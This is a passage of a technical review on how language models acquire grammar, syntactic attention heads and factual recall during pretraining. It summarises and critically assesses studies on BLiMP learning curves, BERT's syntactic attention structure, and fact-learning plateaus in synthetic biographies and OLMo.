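Word frequency alone is enough to solve some BLiMP sets. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, tested a unigram model on BLiMP. It got every pair right in seven sets, 98.1% of pairs right in another, and every pair wrong in eight. In one set, the correct sentence has an ordinary pronoun, as in "Tara thinks that she sounded like Wayne", and the wrong one has "herself" in the same place, so always preferring "she" or "he" gives a perfect score without any knowledge of grammar.

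Models learn word frequencies in the first few hundred steps, so they can pass sets like these almost immediately. A threshold of 80% would then give a very early acquisition date for a rule the model has not learned.

### A similar order in different models

Choshen and colleagues trained a standard 12-layer GPT-2 and four small 4-layer versions with different seeds on about 3 billion words of Wikipedia and books. At points throughout training, they measured each model's accuracy on each of the 67 sets and correlated the models' accuracies across the sets. Between the four seeds, the correlation was zero at the start and extremely high by step 10,000, when the models were still poor at predicting text. The 12-layer and 4-layer models reached a given loss at different steps, so the team compared them at equal loss and found a correlation of more than 0.9.

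The team also trained small models on web pages, film subtitles and news. The choice of text affected the lists more than the seed did, though its effect shrank as training continued. Two neural models' lists were most alike when their average scores were about equal, which suggests that a weaker model learns in much the same order as a stronger one but does not get as far. The 5-gram models did not fit this pattern, so similar average scores alone do not make two lists similar.

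These correlations compare the models' scores on each set, not when they learned it. If some sets are harder than others throughout training, two models' scores will be correlated even if the models improve on the sets in different orders. Sets on which a unigram model, which uses only word frequency, gets every item right or every item wrong would also raise the early correlations. But the small GPT-2 models soon became less like the unigram model while staying similar to one another, so word frequency does not explain the later agreement.

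In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 GPT-2 models with different seeds on a Wikipedia collection and tested them every 100 steps on 96 sets of pairs from BLiMP and two other benchmarks. For the 64 sets on which every model ended above chance, they recorded the step at which each model reached 90% of its own final accuracy. The order of these steps correlated at 0.74 on average between models. This is good evidence for a shared order, although all 48 runs used the same architecture and text.

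The order itself is less reliable because a skill counts as learned when the model reaches 90% of its own final accuracy, however low that is. Agreement in simple sentences ranked among the last skills learned, while a test with a question word far from its gap ranked among the first. Evanson and colleagues point out that a model that ends barely above chance can cross the threshold early through noise.

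To see what information the models used at each stage, Choshen and colleagues trained two restricted versions of the small GPT-2. One could use all the preceding words and the other only the last five, but neither could use their order. Early in training, the ordinary model's scores were closer to those of the restricted models than to those of n-gram models, so it seems to have depended more on which words came before than on their order. Its scores later became closer to those of n-gram models, especially the bigram model, and then that similarity declined too. How deeply a sentence's phrases are nested also came to predict the model's errors better than the sentence's length did. These results fit a gradual shift from relying on nearby words to relying on sentence structure, but two models can have similar scores without working in the same way.

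Accuracy on nearly all the morphology sets, which test word forms such as plurals and verb endings, rose gradually to a median of 85%. Accuracy on the sets that combine syntax with meaning stayed close to chance. When the team grouped the learning curves by shape, the groups often included rules from different linguistic categories, so a model may learn two rules in the same category at quite different times.

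### More data and longer training

Another way to study the order is to train separate models on different amounts of text. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) tested 12 RoBERTa models, which are masked models similar to BERT, with three for each training size of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested a standard RoBERTa model trained on about 30 billion words.

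Nearly all the improvement in agreement came between 1 and 10 million words of training data. For filler-gap links and islands, 90% of the improvement came between 1 and 100 million words. An island is a part of a sentence that a question word cannot be taken out of, which is why "Which is John fixing bikes?" is wrong. Accuracy on quantifiers, such as telling "Nobody ate more than two cookies" from the unacceptable "Nobody ate at least two cookies", stayed poor even in the model trained on 30 billion words. Across all the grammar tests, models trained on 100 million words came within 9 points of human accuracy, and training on 30 billion words added only 6 more.

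Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why models learn agreement first. It usually links words that are close together, and many sentences contain several examples of it, while questions with distant gaps are rarer. The experiment cannot separate the effects of distance and frequency.

These amounts measure how much text a model needs, not when a skill appears in a single run. Ten million words are roughly 13 million tokens, which Pythia processes in about six steps. A Pythia model has learned almost nothing after six steps, but a model trained only on those 10 million words can go through them many times. A skill that needs 10 million words of data can therefore appear much later than the 10-millionth word of a large run. The type of model also matters. According to *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, masked models tend to do better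 on BLiMP than next-token models of the same size or trained on the same amount of text.

Trends from small datasets have also been a poor guide to larger ones. Warstadt and colleagues trained LSTMs on up to 83 million tokens and found that each doubling of the data added about 6 points on pronoun agreement but only 0.4 on islands. They estimated that, at these rates, reaching human accuracy on the hardest categories would take well over 10²⁰ tokens. But GPT-2 large, which they estimate was trained on about 8 billion tokens, scored 71% on islands, compared with 47% for the LSTM, when the LSTM trend implied a gain of only 2 or 3 points. GPT-2 is also larger and has a different architecture. Size is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, though, because GPT-2 models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters had almost the same overall score.

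In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model first learns the phrases that occur in its training text. They trained small models on about 200 million tokens and saved them every 100 steps. For each BLiMP pair, they picked out the shortest phrase that contained the contrast and the context needed to judge it, then checked whether the phrase from either sentence occurred word for word in the training text. In five of the six sets that met their selection criteria, accuracy reached 80% earlier on pairs with such a phrase than on the other pairs. In at least two of three runs, the gap was larger than in most of 1,000 random splits of the same pairs.

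The result fits a model that handles familiar phrases before it generalizes, but it does not establish that having seen the phrases made the difference. Phrases in the training text also tend to contain more common words, and random splits do not control for that. Muckatira and colleagues also counted a phrase as seen if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so a model could pass a "seen" pair before it had been trained on the phrase.

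### Word forms and meaning in released checkpoints

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues studied word forms and found that Pythia starts to learn them before 100 million tokens and plateaus at 1 to 10 billion. Instead of using BLiMP, they wrote 32 test cases of their own, 12 for verbs, 11 for nouns and 9 for pronouns. Each case compares two endings of the same sentence, such as "books." and "book." after "I love". The endings usually include the full stop because, without it, "book" might score well as the start of "book shops".

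The dates are approximate because the team tested 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. Those nearest the onset are at steps 32 and 64 (67 and 134 million tokens), and those around the plateau are at about 1, 2, 6 and 27 billion tokens.

It is also unclear how much grammar the onset reflects. For individual examples, the study dates the onset to when the probability of the correct ending starts to rise, which can happen before that ending becomes more probable than the wrong one. Full stops are among the first tokens that models learn to predict, and a model that had learned only this would make both "books." and "book." more probable. The onset is also close to the time when Pythia's predictions depend mostly on word frequency, so the later plateau is better evidence that the model has learned word forms.

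By the plateau, Pythia and Olmo 3 preferred the correct ending by a factor of about 30 to 35 overall, but they still got some cases wrong. Every model tested assigned a higher probability to "This book is my" than to "This book is mine". After "Smiles indicate", the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model preferred "happy" to "happiness", but the 410-million, 1-billion and 12-billion models did not. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues suggest that performance can get worse and then better again as models grow. One example with one run per size is too little evidence to distinguish such a pattern from chance.

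Olmo 3 reached the plateau after 10 to 100 billion tokens, about ten times as many as Pythia. Its batches hold twice as many tokens, but that would account for only a twofold difference if both models needed the same number of steps. Olmo 3's checkpoints start too late to show whether the onset was later as well.

In *CxMP*, Oba and Sugawara (2026) ran BLiMP, a broader test of grammar, on checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and 13B. They report that the models solved roughly 80% of "linguistic phenomena" by around 50 billion tokens and then gained only one or two points. Since the gains are in points, the 80% is probably an average accuracy. GPT-2 large had already scored 81.5% on BLiMP in 2019, so the plateau may come partly from test sets that models keep getting wrong. It does not show that the models had finished learning grammar by 50 billion tokens.

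Oba and Sugawara's benchmark, CxMP, tests models on the meanings of sentence patterns, called constructions. For example, "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that helping Emma is harder, so a model should give "Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa" a higher probability as the next sentence than the version with the names swapped. The benchmark covers nine constructions in about 43,000 pairs. OLMo 2's scores on it rose slowly from about 10 billion tokens until the end of training.

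Oba and Sugawara think that during this slow rise, the models first guessed, then used a shortcut, then became more accurate. After "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", a model should choose "Gianna" as the person who provided the receipt and "Nancy" as the person who received it. A model that always chose "Gianna" would get one question right and the other wrong. They base their interpretation on two gaps in accuracy, one between such questions and one between sentences with the names in their original and swapped positions. Both gaps were small at first, grew, and then shrank near the end.

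Meaning may appear to be learned late partly because the tests for it are harder in other ways. A BLiMP item usually tests one short sentence, while CxMP requires the model to connect two, often with stilted wording such as "The one who received the receipt is Nancy". For one construction, with sentences like "She kicked at the ball", which leaves open whether she hit it, a majority of three human judges chose the official answer only 68% of the time. For the other constructions, a majority did so at least 97% of the time, and GPT-5 interpreted most of the nine constructions correctly, so most of the test is sound.

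*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tested the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model at 19 checkpoints on paired-focus constructions, such as "not to mention". Scores on the different constructions rose along broadly similar curves. The curves were noisier for Ettin-encoder-400m and Ettin-decoder-1b, whose checkpoints were 8 to 9 billion tokens apart.

### Children and GPT-2

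Children learn some kinds of sentence in a fairly fixed order. Evanson and colleagues used data from an earlier study of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to almost 6 years. The children's speech at home suggested three stages: simple sentences with a subject and a verb, then questions with words such as "what", then more complex structures such as relative clauses ("the boy that I saw").

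Evanson and colleagues gave the models one test of subject-verb agreement for each stage, with a pass mark of 55%. Of the 48 GPT-2 models, 46 passed the three tests in the same order as children. They calculate the probability of this happening by chance as (1/6)^46, which is valid only if the models are independent. But the models share an architecture and a training text, and tend to learn everything in the same order. The chance that this shared order matches the children's is about one in six.

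The agreement tests are only a stand-in for the structures that the children produced, and the models could pass without those structures. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", both nouns are singular, so a model can choose "is" by looking at the nearer one. When the nearer noun differed in number from the subject, the models did not beat chance on the relative-clause test and barely reached chance on questions. A GPT-2 large model trained on far more text scored above 75% on these cases. The similarity with children is therefore limited to a few agreement tests, and in the hardest one the models relied on a shortcut.

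Evanson and colleagues also found that the models learned skills in parallel, without finishing the easier ones first. In 95% of the tests on which the models ended above chance, accuracy was already rising within the first 300 steps. Those steps cover only about 2.5 million tokens, so some of the early gains may reflect word frequency rather than the start of grammar learning.

### When scores fall

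Some scores get worse during training. In the models that Evanson and colleagues trained, accuracy on sentences that needed a plural verb rose sharply and then dropped, while accuracy on those that needed a singular verb dropped and then rose. The models began with a bias towards plural verbs. They lost this bias in simple sentences but not in questions or relative clauses. Averaging the singular and plural cases would hide most of these changes.

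Choshen and colleagues found several test sets on which their small GPT-2 models did well at first and then got worse. One was the set with "she" and "herself", which a model can solve perfectly by preferring ordinary pronouns. The models seem to have lost this preference as they moved away from simple word statistics, before they learned the actual rule. The decline need not be permanent, since GPT-2 large and a fully trained LSTM both scored at least 96% on the same set.

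Other declines continue to the end of the run. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text. On pairs such as "It's herself who Karen criticized" and "It's herself who criticized Karen", its accuracy rose at first and then gradually fell well below chance. GPT-2 large scored 37% on this set, compared with 78% for people. A score below 50% means the model usually prefers the wrong sentence, perhaps because "who criticized Karen" is a more common sequence of words.

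The table shows roughly how much training data models see before they learn each main kind of grammar. Amounts in words are the sizes of separate training sets, and amounts in tokens are points within a single training run.

| Phenomenon | Approximate onset | Shape of curve | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms, Pythia | before 100 million tokens | rises, then level from 1–10 billion | Shirin Abkenar and colleagues |
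| Word forms, Olmo 3 | not visible in the checkpoints | rises, then level from 10–100 billion tokens | Shirin Abkenar and colleagues |
| Agreement, RoBERTa | 1–10 million words | steep, then nearly flat | Zhang and colleagues |
| Filler-gap links and islands, RoBERTa | 1–100 million words | slower rise | Zhang and colleagues |
| Quantifiers, RoBERTa | not learned with 30 billion words | stays low | Zhang and colleagues |
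| BLiMP as a whole, OLMo 2 | about 80% by 50 billion tokens | nearly flat afterwards | Oba and Sugawara |
| Meaning of constructions, OLMo 2 | about 10 billion tokens | gradual until the end | Oba and Sugawara |
| Singular verbs, GPT-2 | early in training | falls, then rises | Evanson and colleagues |
| "She" over "herself", small GPT-2 | almost immediately | high, then falls | Choshen and colleagues |
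| "It's herself who …", GPT-2 124M | early in training | rises, then falls below chance | *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* |

All these tests are in English, which has unusually simple verb endings. Apart from "be", a present-tense verb changes only after "he", "she", "it" or a singular noun. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which fully trained models had more trouble with word forms in agglutinative languages, which build words from strings of suffixes. They also cite evidence that common tokenizers split words without regard to the boundaries between their meaningful parts. Word forms in such languages could take longer to learn and might come later in the order.

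## Syntactic attention heads in BERT

BLiMP scores can show when a model begins to prefer grammatical sentences, but not what changed inside it. Chen and colleagues looked for that change in BERT's attention heads. Their study, first posted in 2023 and presented at ICLR in 2024, is the most detailed account of an abrupt transition in grammar. BERT is a masked language model, so the timing of its transition does not carry over to next-token models such as Pythia.

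The team trained its own BERT models on Wikipedia and books, with three seeds for each setup. The models have 12 layers with 12 heads per layer, and each training step covers 256 passages of 512 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens. The team planned runs of a million steps but analyzed only the first 300,000, because longer runs often became numerically unstable.

### Reading a parse from attention weights

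A dependency parse links every word in a sentence except the main one to its parent, the word it modifies or depends on. In "The old dog chased cats", "dog" is the parent of "the" and "old", and "chased" is the parent of "dog" and "cats". Each link has a type. For example, "dog" is the subject of "chased" and "cats" is its object.

Some of BERT's heads specialize in one type of link. One head may connect verbs with their objects, and another may connect adjectives with their nouns. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure (SAS). They measure it with the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the share of words for which the attention weights point to the right parent:

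1. For each word, each head's guess at the parent is the other word with the strongest attention to or from it. Suppose "dog" gives 0.5 of its attention to "chased", "old" gives 0.3 of its attention to "dog", and all other weights involving "dog" are smaller. The head's guess for "dog" is then "chased", which is correct.
2. For each type of link, the method picks the head with the most correct guesses.
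3. The UAS is the accuracy of these best heads over all links. If the best head for subjects gets 60 out of 100 right and the best head for adjectives gets 90 out of 100, the UAS for these 200 links is 75%.

The test used 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*. "Unlabeled" means that a guess is scored only on whether the parent is right, not on the type of link.

A head can score fairly well on this test without representing grammar. English adjectives usually come just before their nouns, so a head that links neighboring words will connect many adjectives to their parents. The UAS does not subtract the score such a head would get.

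### A drop in loss, then attention, then grammar

In all three ordinary runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, an interval covering about 3% of the 300,000 steps analyzed, or 1.3 billion tokens. The UAS jumped at the start of this drop, then leveled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy then rose sharply. To score a BLiMP sentence, the team masked each token in turn and summed the log probabilities the model gave to the masked tokens.

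Chen and colleagues dated both jumps with the acceleration formula, calling the jump in UAS the "structure onset" and the jump in BLiMP the "capabilities onset". Both jumps remained clear on continuous metrics and on other measures of training progress, but the team accepts that a different architecture or optimizer might remove them.

At the structure onset, BERT also got better at predicting hidden words from contexts of every length, and after fine-tuning it did better on most tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Its accuracy on some BLiMP categories fell. The intrinsic dimension of BERT's internal states (roughly, how many independent numbers are needed to describe them) increased between the two onsets, although it declined for most of training. Because so much changed at once, the order of events is weak evidence that the heads produced the gain in grammar.

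The MultiBERTs support the finding that the change comes early, but not the order in which UAS and BLiMP scores improve. Their UAS had already leveled off by step 20,000, and their BLiMP gain seems to have happened by then too. The transition also came somewhat earlier than in the team's own runs, so its exact timing depends on the training set-up.

Similar jumps occur outside language. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, 2024) describes a transformer that learned to fill in missing matrix entries. Its loss dropped suddenly as its attention heads switched to patterns suited to the task.

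### Penalizing attention between linked words

To test whether the heads matter, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

L_MLM is the ordinary loss on hidden tokens. The sum runs over all pairs of words with a dependency link. For each pair, γ is the highest attention that any head gives from the first word to the second, plus the highest that any head gives in the other direction. If those two values are 0.5 and 0.2 for "dog" and "chased", γ is 0.7. Since γ uses the strongest head, moving the link to another head does not avoid the penalty.

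A positive λ suppresses SAS and a negative λ promotes it. The team set λ to 0.001 to suppress SAS temporarily. If a passage has 400 links with an average γ of 0.7, this penalty adds 0.28 to an ordinary loss of about 2.

The table shows average scores over three seeds, at 100,000 and then 300,000 steps.

| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77, then 1.55 | 0.74, then 0.74 | 0.74, then 0.75 |
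| SAS promoted throughout | 2.39, then 2.17 | 0.59, then 0.63 | 0.74, then 0.77 |
| SAS suppressed throughout | 2.02, then 1.76 | 0.69, then 0.73 | 0.67, then 0.62 |
| SAS suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75, then 1.55 | 0.74, then 0.75 | 0.75, then 0.76 |

When SAS was suppressed throughout training, neither the UAS nor BLiMP accuracy showed a clear jump. Promoting SAS throughout lowered the loss early but left the model much worse at predicting hidden words later.

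### Is SAS necessary for grammar?

The penalty probably lowered BLiMP scores by changing something beyond the model's general quality. In the table, the suppressed model after 300,000 steps had about the same loss as the ordinary model after 100,000 (1.76 and 1.77) and nearly the same GLUE score, but its BLiMP accuracy was 0.62 instead of 0.74. The promoted model had the worst loss and GLUE scores, but its BLiMP accuracy was at least as good as the ordinary model's. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three seeds and the standard error of the suppressed model's final BLiMP score is 0.05.

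Chen and colleagues also suppressed SAS for different lengths of time, which moved the structure onset. The jump in BLiMP score still came after the onset each time. This is better evidence than the order of events in ordinary runs.

It is harder to show that the syntactic links themselves are what matters, because linked words are often next to each other and the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general. In the suppressed model, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. A model that can't easily attend to neighboring words may have trouble with word order and agreement even if it doesn't need specialized syntactic heads. A useful control would penalize attention between unlinked words equally close together, but Chen and colleagues report no such run. They acknowledge that the cause may be something closely associated with SAS rather than SAS itself.

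The suppressed model still beat chance on BLiMP, so it is also too strong to call SAS "necessary" for grammar as a whole, although some of the model's correct answers may have come from word frequency. The results support the narrower claim that BERT needs SAS or something close to it to reach its usual level on these tests.

### Why the first few thousand steps matter

In further runs, the team suppressed SAS at the start and then set λ to zero. Ending the penalty at step 3,000 gave the best result at 100,000 steps, but the loss was only 0.02 lower than in ordinary training, and this advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps. The UAS also jumped earlier and higher than in ordinary training. The team chose step 3,000 because it gave the lowest test loss, and choosing this way tends to exaggerate a gain.

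While SAS was suppressed, the loss had a different sharp drop at around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues think the model was learning to use the general content of a passage instead of the structure around each word. To check this, they hid one token in segments of various lengths. The suppressed model improved first on the longest segments and later on shorter ones. The ordinary model seemed to improve on all lengths at once, but the team saved checkpoints less often at that stage and could have missed some lengths improving before others.

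If the penalty ended well before step 6,000, SAS formed normally. The longer it continued, the later and smaller the jump in UAS became, until there was no clear jump. Ending the penalty during the drop at around step 6,000 gave the worst loss, GLUE and BLiMP scores. The pattern was much the same when the team tested every model exactly 50,000 steps after the penalty ended, so less time to recover does not explain it.

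Chen and colleagues conclude that SAS competes with the other strategy, and that changing the training objective during a transition can do lasting harm. However, all the runs used the same learning-rate warm-up, which ended at step 10,000, so the harm could depend partly on the learning rate at step 6,000.

### The same sequence in Pythia and GPT-2

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, looked for the transition in next-token models. They wanted to know why a model's surprisal gets better at predicting human reading times early in training and then often gets worse. In Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, the UAS jumped at about 512 million tokens (step 256), and BLiMP accuracy rose sharply right afterwards. They dated the jump to the first checkpoint above a fixed threshold. The previous checkpoint is at step 128, so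 the jump could have happened anywhere between the two.

At step 256, Pythia's predictions still mostly follow the frequencies of words and word pairs. Some of the jump in UAS may therefore come from heads that have learned to attend to neighboring words, because a word's syntactic parent is often next to it.

Pythia learned number agreement later. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tested the 1-billion-parameter model and ten runs of the 410-million one on pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". A pair counted as correct only if the model preferred "is" after the first and "are" after the second. Up to step 512, the models always preferred singular verbs, and all got less than 2% of pairs right. By step 2,000, the 1-billion model got 99% right and the median 410-million run got 96.9%. As in BERT, attention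 changed before behavior. But Pythia's first induction heads also form between steps 512 and 1,000, so the timing does not show which change mattered for agreement.

Aoyama and Wilcox also tested causation by training two-layer GPT-2 models with a similar penalty on attention between linked words. Without the penalty, the UAS rose abruptly between 16 and 64 million tokens. With the weaker penalty (λ = 0.001), it rose briefly and then sank almost to zero, and with the stronger one (λ = 0.01), it hardly rose at all. From the point of the abrupt rise onward, BLiMP accuracy was highest without the penalty and lowest with the stronger one.

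This extends the BERT result to next-token models, but only very small ones. It also has the same weakness, because the penalty again affects attention to nearby words. Aoyama and Wilcox trained other models with a penalty on copying, which could have served as a comparison, but they report BLiMP curves only for the syntactic penalty. In their ordinary GPT-2 models, BLiMP accuracy was already rising at about 4 million tokens, before the jump in UAS, so at least some of the gain came without that jump.

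OLMo is less suitable for this test because the checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B start too late to catch a jump at Pythia's token count. Aoyama and Wilcox describe Pythia as the only model family whose public checkpoints cover the transition. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares Pythia 1B with an OLMo model, but it tracks features (patterns in a model's internal activations) rather than attention heads. Between 1 and 4 billion tokens, Pythia's most influential features for grammar responded to specific tokens or irregular word forms, while later features responded to broader grammatical categories. OLMo showed a similar shift over a longer stretch of training.

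### Why finished models may not show the link

Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between final UAS and BLiMP score across the 25 MultiBERTs, though one might expect one if SAS helps a model learn grammar. They report R² values of −317 for BLiMP and −2,821 for the loss, which are impossible for an ordinary fitted line. These values probably come from treating the UAS as a direct prediction of the BLiMP score or the loss, so the plotted results are a better guide.

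The missing correlation is compatible with SAS being necessary. The MultiBERTs were all trained normally, so the comparison probably includes no models without SAS. If grammar needs only a certain amount of SAS, differences above that amount will not matter. In the runs with SAS promoted, BLiMP scores jumped before UAS had leveled off, which fits this explanation. With only 25 models, a correlation also has to be stronger than about 0.4 to be significant, so the comparison could miss a weak relationship.

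Similar results come from probes, which are small classifiers trained to recover sentence structure from a model's internal states. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that probe performance does not explain how well models do on targeted grammar tests.

Syntactic heads may also matter more while a model is learning than afterwards. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) tested four heads in the finished GPT-2 small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. Each head had to find the subject at least 10% more often than a rule that always picks the word before the verb, so the selection accounted for position, which the UAS does not.

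The test used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", which can continue with "blooming" (the flower) or "made" (the bed). At the verb, the team forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun. They scored the model's preference from 0 (treating the bed as the subject) to 1 (treating the flower as the subject). The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still usually favored the right noun. This drop was not reliably larger than the drop from forcing four random heads to do the same. A measure based on the whole vocabulary showed a somewhat larger effect for the syntactic heads.

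Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the model carry the same information, or that the heads are left over from an earlier stage when they mattered more. They could not test the second explanation because GPT-2 has no public intermediate checkpoints, and they propose testing it on Pythia.

Yao and colleagues found that the heads Pythia uses for subject-verb agreement change during training. They measured each head's importance by replacing its output with an average, or with its output for the version of the sentence with the other subject number. In the 1-billion-parameter model, two heads in the last layer carried the subject's number at first. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, although accuracy had been high since step 2,000. None of the 11 runs had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 as at the end. Yao and colleagues chose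 these heads by their effect on the verb, not by where they attend, so the early ones may not be the syntactic heads identified by UAS.

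## Factual recall

To complete "The capital of Australia is", a model needs the stored fact about Canberra and a general mechanism for getting from a name and a question to a stored answer. One set of attention heads and layers can serve many facts, so a model could develop this mechanism early and keep storing individual facts for the rest of training. The best evidence on the mechanism comes from small models trained on made-up biographies. For storage, there is also evidence from an experiment in which researchers inserted invented facts into OLMo's natural pretraining text.

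### Three phases in made-up biographies

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of fictional people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. The attributes were chosen at random, so the model could not infer one from another. Each biography has one sentence per attribute, such as "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics". The team wrote 25 templates for each attribute. For each person, they used 20 in training and kept five for testing, so the model could not pass by reproducing a training sentence.

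The score is the total surprisal of the attribute's tokens. A model can learn which answers are possible without learning any facts about individuals. With 200 equally likely universities, such a model's surprisal on the university would be ln 200, or 5.3, and its average over all six attributes would be about 6.8. A model with a lower average must have stored something about particular people.

Training had three phases. The loss fell quickly to the level of a model with no facts about individuals, stayed there for a long time, and then fell again as the model gradually linked people to their attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Doubling the population halves how often each person appears, so the plateau ended after roughly the same number of biographies per person. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a model must be trained on several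 biographies of the same person before it can link the attributes to that person.

The three phases also appeared at other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network. Most of these checks used one seed, but five runs of the main experiment with different seeds gave very similar curves.

As the model began to recall people from its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in that data. This fits the idea that the model learns general machinery for recall, because a model that has learned to look up names may do so even for people it has stored nothing about.

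### Borrowing attention from a later checkpoint

Zucchet and colleagues summarize earlier research on fully trained models, which describes recall in three steps. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then add stored information about the person. Finally, at the position just before the answer, a later attention head attends to the name and copies the relevant attribute.

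That last head also affects how fast the model can store facts. During training, the error in the answer travels back to the tokens that the heads attended to. If they attended mostly to "holds a degree in", little of the error reaches the name, where the feed-forward layers need to store the fact. The team therefore suspected that the plateau lasts until the heads learn to attend to names, and tested this with attention patching:

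1. They trained a reference model and saved it at several points.
2. They restarted training from the same initial weights.
3. Throughout the new run, they replaced the model's attention patterns with those that one saved reference model produced on the same text. The rest of the model trained normally.

Patterns from later in the plateau made the new model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated the new model's plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At those steps, the reference model attended to the words that identify the attribute but attended little to the name. Its attention to names then rose throughout the plateau, while its score hardly changed.

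Attention patterns from the plateau also helped, although the reference model had stored almost nothing about individuals by then. Information about the answers leaking through the patterns therefore cannot explain much of the result, and the test is good evidence that the attention machinery forms first and speeds up storage. In the test that Baherwani and colleagues ran on Pythia, by contrast, later attention patterns improved an answer without further training.

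Further training can also damage stored facts without damaging the mechanism for recalling them. When a finished model was trained on facts about new people, its recall of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, but its attention patterns barely changed. A small network with no attention layers forgot in a similar way, which suggests the facts were lost mainly in the feed-forward layers.

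### Uneven data shortens the plateau

In real text, some people appear far more often than others. To imitate this, Zucchet and colleagues ranked the people and sampled them with these probabilities:

probability of person i ∝ 1 / i^α

With α = 0, every person appears equally often in the biographies. With α = 0.7 and 64,000 people, about 23% of the biographies describe the most common 1% of people, and the rarest person appears about 30% as often as they would with α = 0. Raising α from zero shortened the plateau, which was shortest at values between 0.6 and 0.8 for every population size tested. Higher values lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to a few people.

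After the plateau, uneven data slows the model's learning about the rare people. The best balance for final recall therefore depended on the length of training and the number of people. Uneven sampling helped most when the plateau would otherwise have taken up much of the run.

The team could get both benefits by changing the data during training. They started with a small group of people, then switched to sampling everyone evenly. When the population was large, this gave better final recall than any fixed distribution they tried. The mechanism learned on the first group apparently helped the model learn about everyone else, which is further evidence that the mechanism is general. Chen, Cheng and colleagues report a similar benefit in *What Should Data Teach?* (2026), where early training aimed at forming a circuit improved a 350-million-parameter model's later learning of facts.

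### Why names come last

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, May 2026) offers another explanation for the plateau, based on a theoretical analysis of a simplified one-layer transformer. In this transformer, each token separately raises or lowers the score of each possible answer. Template words such as "degree" appear in many biographies, so the model learns what they predict before it learns what the names predict. A correct answer needs both, so accuracy stays flat until the model has also learned what the names predict.

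They checked this account against a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that they trained from scratch on biographies. During the plateau, the model's answers to each template were more concentrated than later, as expected if it relied on the template and neglected the name. This agrees with the attention patterns in the earlier study but does not establish that token frequency caused the delay. Token frequency alone also cannot explain why the plateau lasts longer with more people. Zucchet and colleagues drew first, middle and last names from fixed lists, so adding people makes each full name rarer but not the separate names within it.

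The experiments of Wang and colleagues also show how much the wording of a test can affect when a model appears to have learned a fact. With one biography per person, their Pythia model predicted the first token of an attribute correctly 96% of the time in sentences from its training text, but only 15% of the time in new sentences. With five biographies per person, it scored about 95% on both. If a test reuses the training sentences, a fact could therefore appear to be learned long before the model can recall it in other words.

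### Changing machinery in OLMo

In natural pretraining, the components used for factual recall seem less stable. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tracked these components across OLMo 7B's checkpoints. General-purpose attention heads dominated early in training, and more specialized ones developed later. Some heads that helped produce particular answers changed roles, and many that had become inactive later became active again with specialized functions. The feed-forward layers appeared to change less. The set of heads used for copying also changes during training.

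OLMo learned relations whose answers are places faster and more reliably than relations whose answers are names. The study attributes this to the more specialized components that names require. Frequency could also contribute, since any given country or large city tends to appear in text more often than any given person.

### Inserting invented facts into OLMo

To study how models store individual facts, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed OLMo's pretraining from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They used the original training text but, at points they chose, inserted 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars led by a politician called Zorgon.

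The model saw one set of 40 passages once, a second set of 40 ten times in identical words, and a third set of 40 ten times in different paraphrases, with 100 steps between repetitions. At each step, the team measured the log probability of the missing phrase in three kinds of test sentence. Some came directly from the passage, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine information from several sentences.

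The log probability jumped after each exposure, peaked within 50 steps, and then declined until the next exposure. The peak was delayed because the optimizer spreads the effect of a batch over several updates. The jumps were largest for sentences from the passage and smallest for sentences that combined information. They were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter model.

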